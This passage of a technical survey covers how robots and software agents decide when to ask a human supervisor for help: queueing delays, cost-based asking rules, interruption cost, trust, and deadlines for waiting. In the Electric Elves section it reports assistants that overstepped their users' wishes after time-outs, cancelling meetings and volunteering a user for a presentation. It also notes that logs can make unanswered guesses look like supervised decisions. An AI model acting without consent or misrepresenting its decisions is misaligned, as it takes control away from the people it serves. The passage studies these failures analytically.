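Part of this rise may be ordinary queueing. If a threat appeared during a 25-second search, a participant might have noticed it but finished the search first, which would have taken another 12.5 seconds on average. If participants always did this and spent all their busy time on searches, this alone would make the average delay nearly 4 seconds longer at 85% utilisation than at 55%. The priority given to threats makes queueing a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

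Donmez and colleagues put the measured relation into a computer simulation of the supervisor and her vehicles. The simulation then reproduced the experimental data more accurately and made better predictions for teams with other mixes of vehicles.

Nehme shows why such a relation helps, using older data from people who directed two, four, six or eight simulated ground robots through a maze. When the simulation assumed that people noticed everything immediately, it overestimated both the number of objects collected and utilisation for teams of four or more. Adding the delay made busy supervisors respond later, so they completed fewer tasks and their utilisation fell, which brought the predictions for these teams closer to the data. But Nehme had chosen the size of the delay to fit the same data, so the better fit is weak evidence that the relation is right.

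The queue calculation for the delivery fleet leaves out this delay too, so its response times for large fleets are probably too short.

### Whether too little work also slows a response

A supervisor with very little to do might respond slowly too. Her attention may drift during a long quiet watch, or she may have started on something else. She may also know less about each robot because she has had no recent reason to check it, so she has more to find out when a request arrives. If very low and very high workloads both slow her down, her performance plotted against workload forms an inverted U that peaks at a moderate load.

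Mitchell and colleagues based this expectation on the Yerkes–Dodson law, which comes from a 1908 paper on how the strength of a stimulus affects the speed of habit formation. Habit formation is very different from supervising robots. The experiments with vehicles are more relevant, but they support only the high-load side of the curve.

In Nehme's experiment, the second group responded more slowly at 30–40% utilisation than at 40–70%, which fits an inverted U. But the third group responded faster at 30–40% than at 60–70%. There were few measurements at low utilisation, and a ten-minute session without long pauses is a poor test of boredom. Nehme left the low end of the curve to future work.

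Participants' scores look more like an inverted U, higher at 60–70% utilisation than at 30–40% or 70–80%. But people scored points by finding objects, and each search kept them busy for about 25 seconds. Someone who completed few searches would have had both a low score and low utilisation, even if she was fully alert.

The maze data are evidence against a large penalty for low load. Nehme's simulation included such a penalty and underestimated how often people with only two robots attended to them. Participants had given themselves extra work by adjusting the robots' routes more than necessary. Real supervisors may do the same on a quiet shift, at least for a while.

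The aircraft experiment didn't settle the question either. People with the most help lost the least time through lost awareness, though Mitchell and colleagues had predicted that those with a moderate amount would. They concluded that everyone had been under considerable load, so any relief was useful. The experiment therefore never reached the low-load end of the curve.

There is a fairly good case for keeping a supervisor's utilisation below about 80%, but a much weaker one for giving her extra work just to keep her alert.

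### Automation that was meant to shorten the waits

Mitchell and colleagues had expected queue waits and interaction waits to shrink with each increase in automation, from the manual display to the superactive one, where aircraft armed and fired automatically unless the participant vetoed it. Interaction waits were shorter with the two most automated displays. Queue waits didn't follow the expected pattern, because the active display's forecasts of busy periods led participants to try to perfect the whole schedule.

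People with the manual display asked to postpone a deadline only when they were about to miss it. Those with the active display also moved deadlines to even out later busy periods, and each move usually shifted the arrival times at other targets. The easier session had enough slack for this, but the harder one did not.

The superactive display had the shortest total waiting time, but it may also have led to more wrong actions. People with the superactive and manual displays destroyed more of the removed targets than the others did, though eight errors among 12 people are too few to show a real difference between displays. Mitchell and colleagues still suspected that participants with the superactive display had become complacent about firing because they saw it as the computer's job.

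A veto also works only if the person has time to use it. Mitchell and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ruff and others in which people supervised four aircraft that acted unless overruled. Shorter time limits raised workload and worsened performance. Participants also tended to carry out the proposed action themselves before the computer could, so the automation didn't save them that step.

In the aircraft experiment, sessions with more waiting caused by lost awareness tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.89). The correlation was weaker for queue waits (−0.59) and statistically insignificant for interaction waits (−0.26). This suggests that helping people notice problems is worth more than speeding up their commands. However, the first correlation is partly built into the method, because a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds of waiting time.

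### Changes to the interface

**A summary of the situation** can shorten the step in which the supervisor rebuilds her picture of a robot. In the aircraft experiment, people with the passive and active displays, which showed the schedule as a timeline, replied to the chat questions faster than those who had it as a table of text. The superactive display also had the timeline, but people using it replied no faster than those with the table. The timeline also carried a risk, because many people with the passive and active displays watched it and rarely looked at the map. They flew aircraft through threat areas that only the map showed. Some tried to fire because the timeline showed that a target was due, then found the aircraft circling over a different one. People with the table had to compare its times with a clock on the map display, so they kept looking at both.

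For robot 2, a summary might read "path half closed by cones, gap on the left". The supervisor wouldn't have to work this out herself, but the summary would leave out a child walking towards the gap if the robot hadn't recognized the child as important. Showing the live picture next to the text reduces this risk, but only if she looks at it.

**A replay** would help when the supervisor needs to know what just happened. The displays in the aircraft experiment didn't show past deadlines, so a participant who came back late to a question about upcoming targets had to remember which ones had since been destroyed or missed. A ten-second clip from robot 2 could show pedestrians using the gap, which a single picture can't. Mitchell and colleagues didn't test replays, so this benefit is plausible but unmeasured. Watching the clip takes time, and the scene may change meanwhile. A clip that starts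 when the robot stopped could also leave out the cause of the problem.

**A narrower question** shortens the decision and the reply. Nehme's 3-second redirections and 25-second searches show how much time a robot could save by doing the search itself and asking only for a choice. But the right answer may not be among the choices. If robot 2 asks only whether the gap is a footpath, the supervisor can say yes without mentioning that a lorry is about to reverse into it. An extra button for "something else is wrong" would let her say so, but it would lengthen the exchange. A veto is narrower still, because the robot treats silence as consent. It then can't tell whether she agreed or never saw the message.

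**An advance warning** lets the supervisor start on the problem before the robot has to stop. Nickerson and Skiena imagine cars that drive themselves except at roundabouts, where an operator takes over. They point out that her attention has to build up shortly before a car reaches the roundabout, so that she knows the situation when she takes control. If this takes 20 seconds while the car is still driving, the car loses no time, but she can't spend those 20 seconds on other robots. Two cars on the same route would therefore need a larger gap between them than the length of the roundabout alone would require.

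Such a warning works only for trouble that someone can foresee, such as a roundabout marked on a map, and not for traffic cones put out that morning. Too many warnings can also do harm, as they did with the active display. Mitchell and colleagues thought the display's poor results might be specific to their design, which did not limit how many busy periods it marked or how far ahead, and did not show how uncertain the forecasts were. A warning that covers only the next request would give a supervisor less reason to rearrange later work.

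## When a question is worth its cost

A supervisor can oversee more robots if each one asks her fewer questions. Robot 2, in front of its cones, could try the gap on the left without asking, and it would usually be right. Asking first makes sense only if the mistakes it prevents would be worse than the interruption and delay it causes.

### The rule for asking or acting

A robot should ask if the loss it can expect to avoid is larger than the interruption cost plus the cost of waiting for the answer:

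(*p* − *q*) × *C* > *I* + *m* × *R*

Here *p* is the chance that the robot decides wrongly alone, and *q* is the chance that the decision is still wrong after the supervisor answers. *C* is the cost of a wrong decision, *I* the interruption cost, *m* the cost of each minute of waiting, and *R* the expected response time. All the costs must be in the same unit, in this example minutes of robot time.

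Suppose robot 2 would misjudge the gap 30% of the time and the supervisor 2% of the time. A mistake loses 10 minutes, because the robot has to back out of a building site and find another way. The interruption counts as 0.5 minutes lost, and each minute of waiting counts as one. Before subtracting the interruption and the wait, asking saves an expected (0.30 − 0.02) × 10 = 2.8 minutes. The question is therefore worthwhile if the average wait for an answer is less than 2.8 − 0.5 = 2.3 minutes.

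In the queue calculation for the delivery fleet, the average response time was 1.5 minutes with five robots and 3.0 minutes with ten. Robot 2 should therefore ask if it shares the supervisor with four others, and guess if it shares her with nine. Guessing costs it 3.0 minutes on average (30% of 10) in either fleet. Only the cost of asking changes:

| Robots sharing the supervisor | Average response time (minutes) | Average cost of asking (minutes) | Chance of error above which asking pays |
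|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 17% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 22% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 37% |
| 15 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 70% |

The cost of asking includes 0.2 minutes for the supervisor's own mistakes. The last column matters to a designer who wants robots to ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level, because a level that suits five robots produces far too many questions with fifteen. The cost of a mistake matters just as much. If it were 30 minutes instead of 10, robot 2 should ask even in the fleet of fifteen.

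A robot acting alone may have other options besides guessing. If robot 2 could avoid the cones with a 2.5-minute detour, that would be better than guessing, and the question would be worth asking only if the answer took less than 1.8 minutes.

### Questions about what a person wants

With a preference query, the robot often can't say in advance what a wrong decision would cost, because it doesn't yet know what the person cares about. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* therefore values a question by how much the answer would reduce the robot's uncertainty. The robot assumes that the person scores each possible movement by adding up features such as speed or distance from an obstacle, each with its own weight. It keeps a probability distribution over those weights and updates it after every answer. The expected information gain of a question is

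the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the person's own uncertainty about the answer,

with both measured in bits. A choice between two options can yield at most one bit. If the robot thinks both answers equally likely and the person has a clear favourite, the question yields the full bit. If the robot is already 90% sure what the person will choose, it yields about 0.47 bits.

The second term keeps the robot from asking questions that nobody can answer. A car learning how fast to merge might ask whether the person prefers 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The car can't predict the answer, but the person can't tell the options apart, so the gain is close to zero. An older method considered only how unpredictable the answer was to the robot, so it would rate a choice between two identical options as ideal. In user studies with 15 people for two simulated tasks and 12 for a real robot arm, participants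 found the questions chosen by information gain easier to answer.

The robot then subtracts a cost from each question's information gain and asks the question with the highest result. According to a theorem in the paper, it should stop exactly when even the best available question has a negative result. This holds because answers overlap, so the robot never learns more from several together than the sum of what it would have learned from each if asked first. None of those questions can be worth more, after costs, than the best one available now. So if the best one has a negative result, any longer series of questions does too.

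This argument still works if questions become more burdensome, for example because the person tires of them, but not if they become less so. A question that isn't worth asking while nine other robots are competing for the supervisor's attention may be worth asking ten minutes later, so a robot in a fleet should treat a decision to stop asking as temporary.

In tests with 100 simulated users in each of four tasks, the stopping rule ended the questions close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. The researchers had set the cost level beforehand to match the point where learning levelled off, so this tests the mathematics more than the choice of cost. In an earlier experiment with real users in the same paper, the robot took about 45 seconds to work out each question, and several participants said that this spoiled the experience. For a delivery robot, that time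 would add to the supervisor's response time.

Bits also can't be converted into minutes. A robot could gain one bit of information that makes no difference to its route. Lindsay, Craenen and Petrick, in *Within Task Preference Elicitation in Net Benefit Planning*, avoid this problem by judging a question's value from the plans that follow from it. In their example, a tour guide robot can ask a visitor during the tour whether he likes the outdoors. The planner makes a plan that branches on the answer. For each type of visitor, it subtracts the cost of the actions and questions along that branch from the value of what the tour achieves, then adds up the results. If the same tour would suit everyone, the question only adds cost, so the planner leaves it out.

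The same calculation applies to robot 5's fork. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the supervisor would put speed first, in which case the longer route wastes 4 minutes. Otherwise she would rather keep clear of the school and would consider the shorter route as bad as a 12-minute delay. The longer route therefore loses 60% of 4 minutes on average, or 2.4 minutes, and the shorter one loses 40% of 12, or 4.8 minutes, so without asking, the robot should take the longer route. A reliable answer would save it the 2.4 minutes. Subtracting 0.5 minutes for the interruption leaves 1.9 minutes for the wait, so robot 5 should also ask in a fleet of five but not in a fleet of ten. Lindsay and colleagues give each question a fixed penalty and don't model the wait, but their method could include it in the penalty.

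### Putting a price on the interruption

The 0.5 minutes for the interruption is the hardest number in the example to justify. Researchers have mostly modelled annoyance and lost concentration with formulas whose numbers a designer has to supply.

Fleming and Cohen base the decision to interact on a model of the particular user: whether she has the knowledge the system needs, is willing to provide it, and would understand the request. Whether she has the knowledge can change the result of the rule considerably. If there is a 20% chance that the supervisor can't tell from the picture what the gap is, and robot 2 then has to guess anyway, its chance of error after asking rises from 2% to 7.6%. The longest response time worth accepting falls from 2.3 to about 1.7 minutes.

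Willingness enters through a formula for "bother cost", which Le, Tabakhi and colleagues (2018), in *Preference Elicitation with Interdependency and User Bother Cost*, take from Fleming's earlier work. It first adds up the questions asked so far, giving less weight to older ones:

*b* = sum over all questions of (the question's own cost × *β*^age)

The discount *β* is a number up to 1, and a question's age is the number of questions asked since. Three questions that cost 1 each, with *β* = 0.95, give *b* = 1 + 0.95 + 0.90 = 2.85. The total bother is then

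(10 − *w*) + (*α*^*b* − 1) / (*α* − 1), with *α* = 1.26 − 0.05*w*,

where *w* is the person's willingness to answer questions, from 0 to 10. For a completely unwilling person, one question comes to 11 points of bother, three questions to 13.6 and ten to 30.7. For a completely willing person the totals are 1, 2.3 and 3.7. Each further question therefore adds more bother for the first person and less for the second. The unwilling person also minds the first question far more than the next two together, which is a reason to save questions up and ask several at once.

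The form of the calculation is plausible, but its inputs are assumptions. In Le and colleagues' example of a system that schedules household devices, a question about one time slot costs 2 and a question about two slots costs 3. They reason that one longer question should bother people less than two short ones. They chose Fleming's formula because many researchers had used it and because it fits how people typically behave in smart homes.

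Points of bother can't be converted into minutes of robot time. Le and colleagues avoid the need to convert them by having their system pick the most useful questions whose total bother stays below a limit. This works well when a household sets up its preferences once, but a robot at work might reach its limit on trivial questions in the morning and be unable to ask a serious one in the afternoon. Weighing each question's benefit against its bother avoids this problem, since a serious question can still justify a lot of bother. To express that bother in minutes, a fleet operator could ask supervisors how many minutes of robot delay they would accept to be spared an interruption.

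With several robots, estimating the burden of a question separately for each robot isn't enough either. *A user modeling approach for reasoning about interaction sensitive to bother*, by Cohen, Jung and colleagues, extends such a model from one agent with one user to many agents, with hospital emergency rooms as the application. There, an agent has to consider whom to ask as well as whether to ask. In the delivery fleet, a robot that last asked a question an hour ago might judge a new one harmless, even though the supervisor has just answered nine questions from other robots. The robots need a shared record of how often anyone has interrupted her.

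### How people experience a robot's questions

Mannem, Macke and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tried to measure the cost directly in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*. Thirty students aged 18 to 22 each walked across a room to one of four stations while keeping ten words in memory. A robot had to bring the pen that belonged to that station, and on the way it asked the person about the destination. It asked about a specific station, about a single shape on the station's sign, or simply where the person was going. It asked from 1.2 to 5 metres away. Each student did one round without questions, then 15 with them.

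The questions had hardly any effect on memory. Students recalled 75.3% of the words in the first round, which had no questions, and between 74.9% and 75.8% in the conditions with questions. Of 27 comparisons with the first round, one was statistically significant, about what chance would produce.

Students did rate the robot as less helpful in every condition where it asked something. They also found it significantly more distracting when it asked the open question and when it asked from 5 metres away. The differences were often smaller than one point on a five-point scale, but the exchange lasted only about 5 seconds. Mannem and colleagues conclude that the burden people perceive differs from the effect on their performance, and that researchers should measure both. They also suggest that a robot should ask while it is nearby, even if it may not need the answer, because it might otherwise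 have to ask from further away.

The finding about helpfulness may have little to do with interruption. A hidden operator controlled the robot and made it bring the right pen whatever the student answered, so the questions never visibly improved anything. The round without questions also always came first. Mannem and colleagues point out that a memory task that is too easy or too hard can hide a real effect. Their experiment reveals little about how harmful it is to pull a supervisor away from a difficult route comparison for a full minute. It does suggest that a designer who looks only at performance will give interruptions too little weight. Robots would then ask too often, and alert fatigue could lengthen the supervisor's response time.

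### Taking the supervisor's trust into account

The rule assumes that a robot that doesn't ask gets to act, but a supervisor who is watching may step in anyway. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, built a policy that accounts for this. In their simulation, a robot with an arm collected objects from grocery shelves while one person watched. For each object, the robot either tried by itself or asked the person to steer the arm. If it tried, the person could let it continue or interrupt and take over. The team scored 3 points when the robot succeeded alone, 1 when it asked for help, 0 when the person interrupted, and −4 when the robot failed. The robot's success rate when working alone was 97% for easy objects and 75% for objects behind obstacles.

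The researchers first fitted a model of trust to data from 33 people, with 71 attempts each. The model treats trust as a hidden state, high or low, that can be inferred only from what people do. With a difficult object, people let the robot continue 94% of the time when trust was high and 43% of the time when it was low. Failures lowered trust. Success often restored it, but only when the object was difficult. Asking for help with a difficult object restored low trust an estimated 13% of the time, but the uncertainty is larger than the estimate itself.

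If the person leaves the robot alone with a difficult object, the robot's expected score is 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points, slightly more than the 1 point for asking. If trust is low, the person will probably interrupt, which lowers the expected score to 0.43 × 1.25, or about 0.5, so the robot should ask. In the policy that Mangalindan and colleagues computed, the robot never asks about easy objects, and it asks about difficult ones unless the probability of high trust is above about 0.73. Comparing only the expected points for the current object, including the chance of interruption, gives almost the same threshold, so the effect of asking on future trust seems to have changed the policy very little.

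Eighteen other people then tried this policy and one that ignored trust, with 20 easy and 20 difficult objects each time. Averaged over all levels of trust, trying a difficult object alone was worth 1.02 points, so the robot that ignored trust never asked. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 without it, and people reported more trust in the trust-aware robot.

The direction of this result is convincing, but the size of the gap may not hold in other experiments. If people had never interrupted, a robot acting alone would have an expected score of about 81, given its success rates, so the median of 84 partly reflects luck or well-timed interruptions. The experiment also didn't test a robot that asked about every difficult object, which would have an expected score of about 76. Each supervisor watched only one robot, whereas a person watching ten would often be looking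 elsewhere when she would have interrupted a robot she distrusts.

### Learning from earlier interventions when to ask

Jiang and colleagues, whose alerts lowered the workload of people supervising a four-legged robot, trained a neural network to predict how much new ground the robot would cover alone and how much it would cover after an intervention. The network also learned when to send an alert. Its inputs were the robot's recent movement, a map of nearby obstacles and the time since the last alert. The training data came from 134 simulated exploration runs in which people, or models of people, set waypoints for a robot in difficulty.

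During training, a step with progress earned 1 point and a step without progress lost 1. An alert earned 6 to 11 points if someone intervened and the robot then covered new ground, and lost 1 point if the intervention achieved nothing. If nobody responded, the alert earned 1 point if the robot stayed stuck and lost 1 if the robot got moving by itself.

In the outdoor experiment, the robot explored an average of 678 square metres with the learned policy, 596 with alerts from fixed rules and 569 without alerts. The learned policy sent fewer alerts than the fixed rules, and a larger share of them led to an intervention and then to progress (63% compared with 47%). The robot also recovered a little faster after an alert, in 11 seconds instead of 14, but this difference was not statistically significant. People's trust in the robot hardly differed between the three conditions.

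In a separate simulation, Jiang and colleagues included a simpler policy that used the two predictions directly. It sent an alert when the robot was likely to make little progress alone and an intervention was likely to help. With simulated novices, the explored area was 190 square metres under the fixed rules, 205 under the simpler policy and 217 under the full one. With simulated experts, it was 199, 219 and 232. More than half of the full policy's gain over the fixed rules came from predicting whether help would be useful, and the rest came from learning how an alert affects what happens later.

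Jiang and colleagues also replayed each of 40 situations with and without an intervention. The robot covered 7.7 square metres more with the intervention. This difference is a direct estimate of the loss that asking avoids. Most studies only assume that loss.

Training barely accounted for the burden a question places on the supervisor. A helpful alert always earned points, however busy the person was. A robot trained this way would ask just as often when it shared a supervisor with nine other robots as when it had one to itself. Jiang and colleagues name competition between robots for attention as future work.

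### Where the rule goes wrong

**The robot may not know that it is wrong.** The example assumes that robot 2's real chance of error is 30%, but the robot can only use its own estimate. If it puts the chance at 5%, asking seems to save only 0.3 minutes, which is less than the time lost to the interruption. The robot then won't ask even an idle supervisor, and it will keep losing 3 minutes per decision on average. The fixed rules that Jiang and colleagues tested would not help, because they react only to a robot that hardly moves or finds no new ground. A delivery robot that drives smoothly to the wrong building shows neither sign, so someone has to check confident robots from time to time.

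**The robot may misjudge the response time.** If it overestimates the wait and guesses when it should have asked, it loses at most 1.3 minutes, because an answer takes at least a minute on average. If it underestimates the wait, the loss has no upper limit unless the robot can set a deadline after which it stops waiting. For example, if robot 2 expects an answer in 1.5 minutes but something like the San Francisco blackout stretches the wait to 20, asking without a deadline loses 17.7 more minutes than guessing would have.

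An average from past data is also a poor guide because the response time depends on what the other robots decide. If all ten robots expect to wait 3.0 minutes and stop asking about gaps like robot 2's, the queue disappears and the question becomes worthwhile again. Suppose every request in the queue calculation concerned such a gap, and a robot that guesses drives on at once. The fleet would then settle where each robot asks in roughly three of every four cases. The average response time would be 2.3 minutes, which makes asking and guessing equally good.

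The robots do better if they can see the queue. With *k* requests ahead, a robot can expect its answer in *k* + 1 minutes, so robot 2 should ask only if there is at most one request ahead of it. If all ten robots followed this rule, they would still ask about seven times in ten, and those that asked would wait 1.5 minutes on average instead of 2.3.

**Waiting and mistakes can also affect other people.** The example counts a minute of waiting as one lost minute of robot time. But robot 2 is waiting on a pavement that the cones have already half closed, and someone in a wheelchair may be unable to get past. If passers-by also lose a minute for every minute it waits, the longest acceptable response time falls from 2.3 to 1.15 minutes, and the robot should no longer ask in a fleet of five. Considering other people can also strengthen the case for asking. A robot that drives into a building site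 may endanger workers there. If that raises the loss from a mistake to 30 minutes, the longest acceptable response time becomes nearly 4 minutes, and the robot should ask even in a fleet of ten.

An operator who counts only lost deliveries will miss both effects. It makes little sense to measure the harm of some mistakes in minutes, and for those a fixed requirement to get confirmation first is easier to defend than any estimate of *C*.

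A question also makes other robots wait. With five robots, robot 2's question has a net benefit of 0.8 minutes, counting only the effects on robot 2 and the supervisor. If even one other robot has to wait an extra minute because of the question, that benefit becomes a net loss.

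## What a robot does while it waits for an answer

In a fleet of ten, robot 2's question about the cones isn't worth asking if the robot stands still until the answer comes, because the robot loses more by waiting 3 minutes than it gains from the answer. But while it waits, it can deliver any parcel it has for a house on the near side of the cones, since that delivery doesn't depend on the answer. It can also take a step that is easy to undo, such as driving a metre into the gap for a better view.

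The robot can also make the wait less harmful without settling the question. Robot 2 could roll back to a wider part of the pavement where people can pass, or tell the customer that the parcel will be late. If the supervisor still hasn't answered by some deadline, the robot can act on its own judgement. If a worker carries the cones away in the meantime, it can withdraw the question.

A robot may do several of these things in turn, and the best order depends on how long the supervisor is likely to take to answer. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe a method for choosing the order, which they developed after simpler methods failed in their own office.

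### Assistants that waited too long, then not long enough

Their system, Electric Elves, served about ten members of a research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had a software assistant called Friday, which ordered lunch, volunteered its user for presentations and rescheduled meetings. Friday's hardest regular decision was whether its user would make it to a meeting on time. The user usually knew best but might take a long time to reply, and by then colleagues could already be in the meeting room.

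The first version of Friday learned from each user's past choices what to do and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues turned up and wasted their time because no answer came. The researchers then added a time limit, so that Friday acted alone if the user hadn't replied within five minutes. This helped, but the system failed in other ways once it ran around the clock. One Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, also after a time-out. It also cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from its training examples. Another Friday postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

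Scerri and colleagues blame the rigid way the assistant handed over decisions. If an assistant hands a decision to its user and waits, it can delay everyone when the user is out of reach. The time limit prevented this by returning the decision to the assistant after five minutes, but the assistant was no better at making it than before.

Five minutes was also too short a limit for many of the questions. Users took about five minutes on average to reply at their workstations, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If replies arrive at a constant rate, 37% of workstation replies and 92% of handheld replies would come after the five-minute limit.

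### Planning for a slow answer

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of two kinds of action. One gives the decision to a person or to the agent itself. The other changes the arrangements with the rest of the team so that a delay does less harm, for example by postponing a meeting. With H for the human, A for the agent and D for a change in arrangements, H(5)A means "ask, wait up to five minutes, then decide alone", and HDA means "ask, postpone if there is no answer, then decide alone". The sequence ends as soon as whoever holds the decision makes it.

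To compare strategies, they calculate the expected utility of each one. For a strategy that asks and takes the decision back at time *T*, it is

∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) × (*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)) d*t* + *S*(*T*) × (*Q*ₐ − *W*(*T*)).

*Q*ₕ and *Q*ₐ are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, accounting for both how likely a mistake is and how serious it would be. *W*(*t*) is the total loss from waiting until time *t*. *P*(*t*) is the probability density of an answer arriving at time *t*, and *S*(*T*) is the probability that none has arrived by *T*. The integral covers the cases in which an answer arrives by *T*, and the last term covers the case in which none does. In the full model, decision quality can also change over time.

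The calculation requires the whole distribution of response times, because the best strategy can differ between two supervisors with the same average. Suppose one supervisor always takes 3 minutes, and another takes 1 minute for nine questions out of ten and 21 minutes for the tenth, which also averages 3. If robot 2 has to stand still while it waits, it should guess at once with the first supervisor, because an answer saves it only 2.8 minutes, less than the wait. With the second, it should wait 1 minute and then guess if no answer has come, which saves 1.5 minutes on average compared with guessing at once.

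In the model for Friday, asking the user worked much better if Friday could later take the decision back. With a small meeting and the user in the office, deciding alone had an expected utility of 14.8 (in arbitrary units), asking and then deciding alone had 41.9, and asking and waiting indefinitely had −277. The last value is low because the model assumes that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so a few very late replies outweigh all the prompt ones. With a large meeting and the user away from the department, asking first had no higher expected utility than deciding alone.

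Gaining extra time helps most when the person is neither very quick nor very slow, because a quick person would have answered anyway and a very slow one still won't answer in time. Longer strategies aren't always better. When Scerri and colleagues generated random teams of 3 to 25 possible decision makers, the best strategy contained more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. If waiting did little harm, it was usually best to give the decision to the most capable party and leave it there. If the harm from waiting grew quickly, it was usually best to give that party a brief chance and then take the decision back.

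### What happened in the office afterwards

The new Friday chose its strategy with a Markov decision process, a method that calculates the best action for each situation from the possible future outcomes. Its penalty settings effectively ruled out postponing the same meeting a fourth time. Over seven months in 2000, the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, and the assistants usually made at least half of those delays on their own. In auctions for seven presentation slots, the software chose the presenter for five.

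According to Scerri and colleagues, none of the earlier disasters happened again, and the remaining mistakes were mostly questions asked a few minutes too early. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the designers had built the new version to avoid exactly those errors, some of the users were the researchers themselves, and the paper gives no rate of wrong decisions for either version.

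People also adapted to what the software did when it got no reply. Some users came to meetings a minute or two early so that Friday would not treat them as late and postpone the meeting. Others felt they had lost privacy because Friday posted their location on a web page. *Electric Elves* (2008), a retrospective on the project, lists privacy, social norms and the agents' control over their own autonomy among the issues that the project had not anticipated. The project had set out to study how software agents coordinate.

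### How long robot 2 should wait

A simple version of the model gives robot 2 a deadline. Let *B*, the value of an answer compared with guessing, be 2.8 minutes. The interruption no longer counts against asking, because the robot has already sent the question. Let answers arrive at a constant rate *h* per minute, however long the robot has waited. With a mean response time of 3 minutes, *h* is 1/3.

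If the robot waits one more short interval d*t*, it gains *B* with probability *h* d*t*, so the expected gain is *hB* d*t*. The expected loss is the current cost per minute times d*t*. The robot should keep waiting as long as *hB* is larger than the cost per minute. Setting the derivative of the expected utility with respect to *T* to zero gives the same condition, with *B* = *Q*ₕ − *Q*ₐ.

Suppose first that waiting costs a constant *c* per minute. Neither *hB* nor *c* changes over time, so the robot should wait until it has an answer if *hB* exceeds *c*, and act at once otherwise. Scerri and colleagues similarly conclude that if costs don't accelerate and the response rate stays constant, an agent that was right to hand over a decision should never take it back. If robot 2 stands still, *c* is 1 and *hB* is 0.93, so it should guess immediately. In a fleet of five, where answers take 1.5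 minutes on average, *hB* is 1.87, so it should wait until it gets an answer. It should keep waiting even after ten minutes of silence, because those minutes are lost either way and the expected remaining wait is still 1.5 minutes.

Now suppose that robot 2 has parcels to deliver on the near side of the cones. Waiting costs nothing at first, but the parcels for the far side get later and later, so the cost per minute rises as *kt*. The robot should wait until *kT* = *hB*, which gives

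*T* = *hB* / *k*.

With *k* = 0.2, the deadline is (2.8 / 3) / 0.2, or about 4.7 minutes. By then the supervisor has answered 79% of the time. Waiting until the deadline saves 1.4 minutes on average compared with guessing at once, while waiting indefinitely saves only 1.0. The question is now worth asking in a fleet of ten, even with 0.5 minutes subtracted for the interruption.

The exact deadline matters little. A deadline of 5 minutes works practically as well as one of 4.7, while a 2-minute deadline still saves 1.1 minutes and a 10-minute deadline saves 1.2. A designer with only rough estimates of *h* and *k* can therefore set a useful deadline.

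The same numbers can be used to decide whether robot 2 should act to gain more time to wait. Suppose that at 4.7 minutes it can make a manoeuvre that brings the loss per minute of waiting back to zero, for example by picking up another parcel for the near side. It is then back in the position it was in when it sent the question, and that position was worth 1.4 minutes. The manoeuvre is worthwhile if it sets the robot back by less than 1.4 minutes.

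The assumption of a constant rate is the weak point, because a message can get lost or the supervisor may never notice it, so a long silence is a sign that no answer is coming. Suppose that in the fleet of five, one request in ten never reaches her, and robot 2 has to stand still while it waits. After about 3 minutes without an answer, the chance that she has the question has dropped from 90% to 54%, and the robot should stop waiting even though the cost per minute of waiting hasn't risen. If the robot received a signal that she had opened the message, it could go on waiting.

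### When silence counts as permission

A robot that acts at its deadline treats silence as consent, as it would under a veto system, even if the supervisor was about to refuse. With a 4.7-minute deadline, robot 2 gets no answer to 21% of its questions and guesses. Its guesses are wrong 30% of the time and the supervisor's answers 2% of the time, so about 8% of all its questions end in a mistake. Four fifths of those mistakes come from unanswered questions. A log that records only the robot's final action would make these mistakes look like supervised decisions.

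The problem gets worse when the supervisor is busy. If the mean response time doubles to 6 minutes, *hB* halves and so does the deadline, to 2.3 minutes. The robot now gives up sooner even though the person takes longer to answer, so 68% of its questions go unanswered and about 21% end in a mistake. Friday's strategies changed in the same direction. In simulations, it asked less as the expected response time grew, and beyond some point it made every decision itself. That may be the best strategy for one assistant with one user. In a fleet, an event that confuses many robots at once would slow every answer, and the robots would start guessing just when their guesses are least reliable. Scerri and colleagues recognized that handing a person many decisions at once makes a prompt reply to any of them less likely, but their model treats each decision in isolation.

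The robot can at least state in its request what it will do if it gets no answer, and when. The supervisor can then tell which questions she can safely leave. After acting, the robot should withdraw the question and report what it did. Otherwise she may spend a minute on a decision the robot has already made, and then believe that it followed her answer.

### Stopping or acting

Stopping when no answer comes isn't always safe, even though it keeps the robot from doing anything the supervisor might have forbidden. A robot that stops halfway across a road blocks cars. An aircraft can't stop at all, and circling uses up its fuel. The first version of Friday did nothing while it waited, which caused problems for the people in the meeting room.

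Which default is better depends on whether anyone can undo the result and on who suffers if it is wrong. The following cases assume that the deadline has passed without an answer:

| Situation | If the robot acts and is wrong | If it stays where it is | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 5 at its fork | The longer route wastes 4 minutes of the operator's time | Parcels arrive later | Take the longer route |
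| Robot 2, site known to be empty | It backs out and the operator loses 10 minutes | It blocks the pavement | Try the gap slowly |
| Robot 2, people working on the site | It may injure a worker | It blocks the pavement | Move to where people can pass, then wait |
| A robot halfway across a road, unsure which door to go to | It delivers to the wrong door | A car may hit it | Finish crossing, then wait |
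| An armed aircraft | It may kill the wrong people | It may miss its target | Do not fire |

With the superactive display in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the default was to fire, so a supervisor could authorize an irreversible action just by being inattentive for half a minute.

In the formula, an answer is less valuable when the action is easier to reverse. If robot 2 enters the gap slowly enough to back out after 2 minutes instead of 10, *B* falls from 2.8 to 0.56 and the deadline falls from 4.7 minutes to just under 1. It is then reasonable for the robot to act early because little can go wrong.

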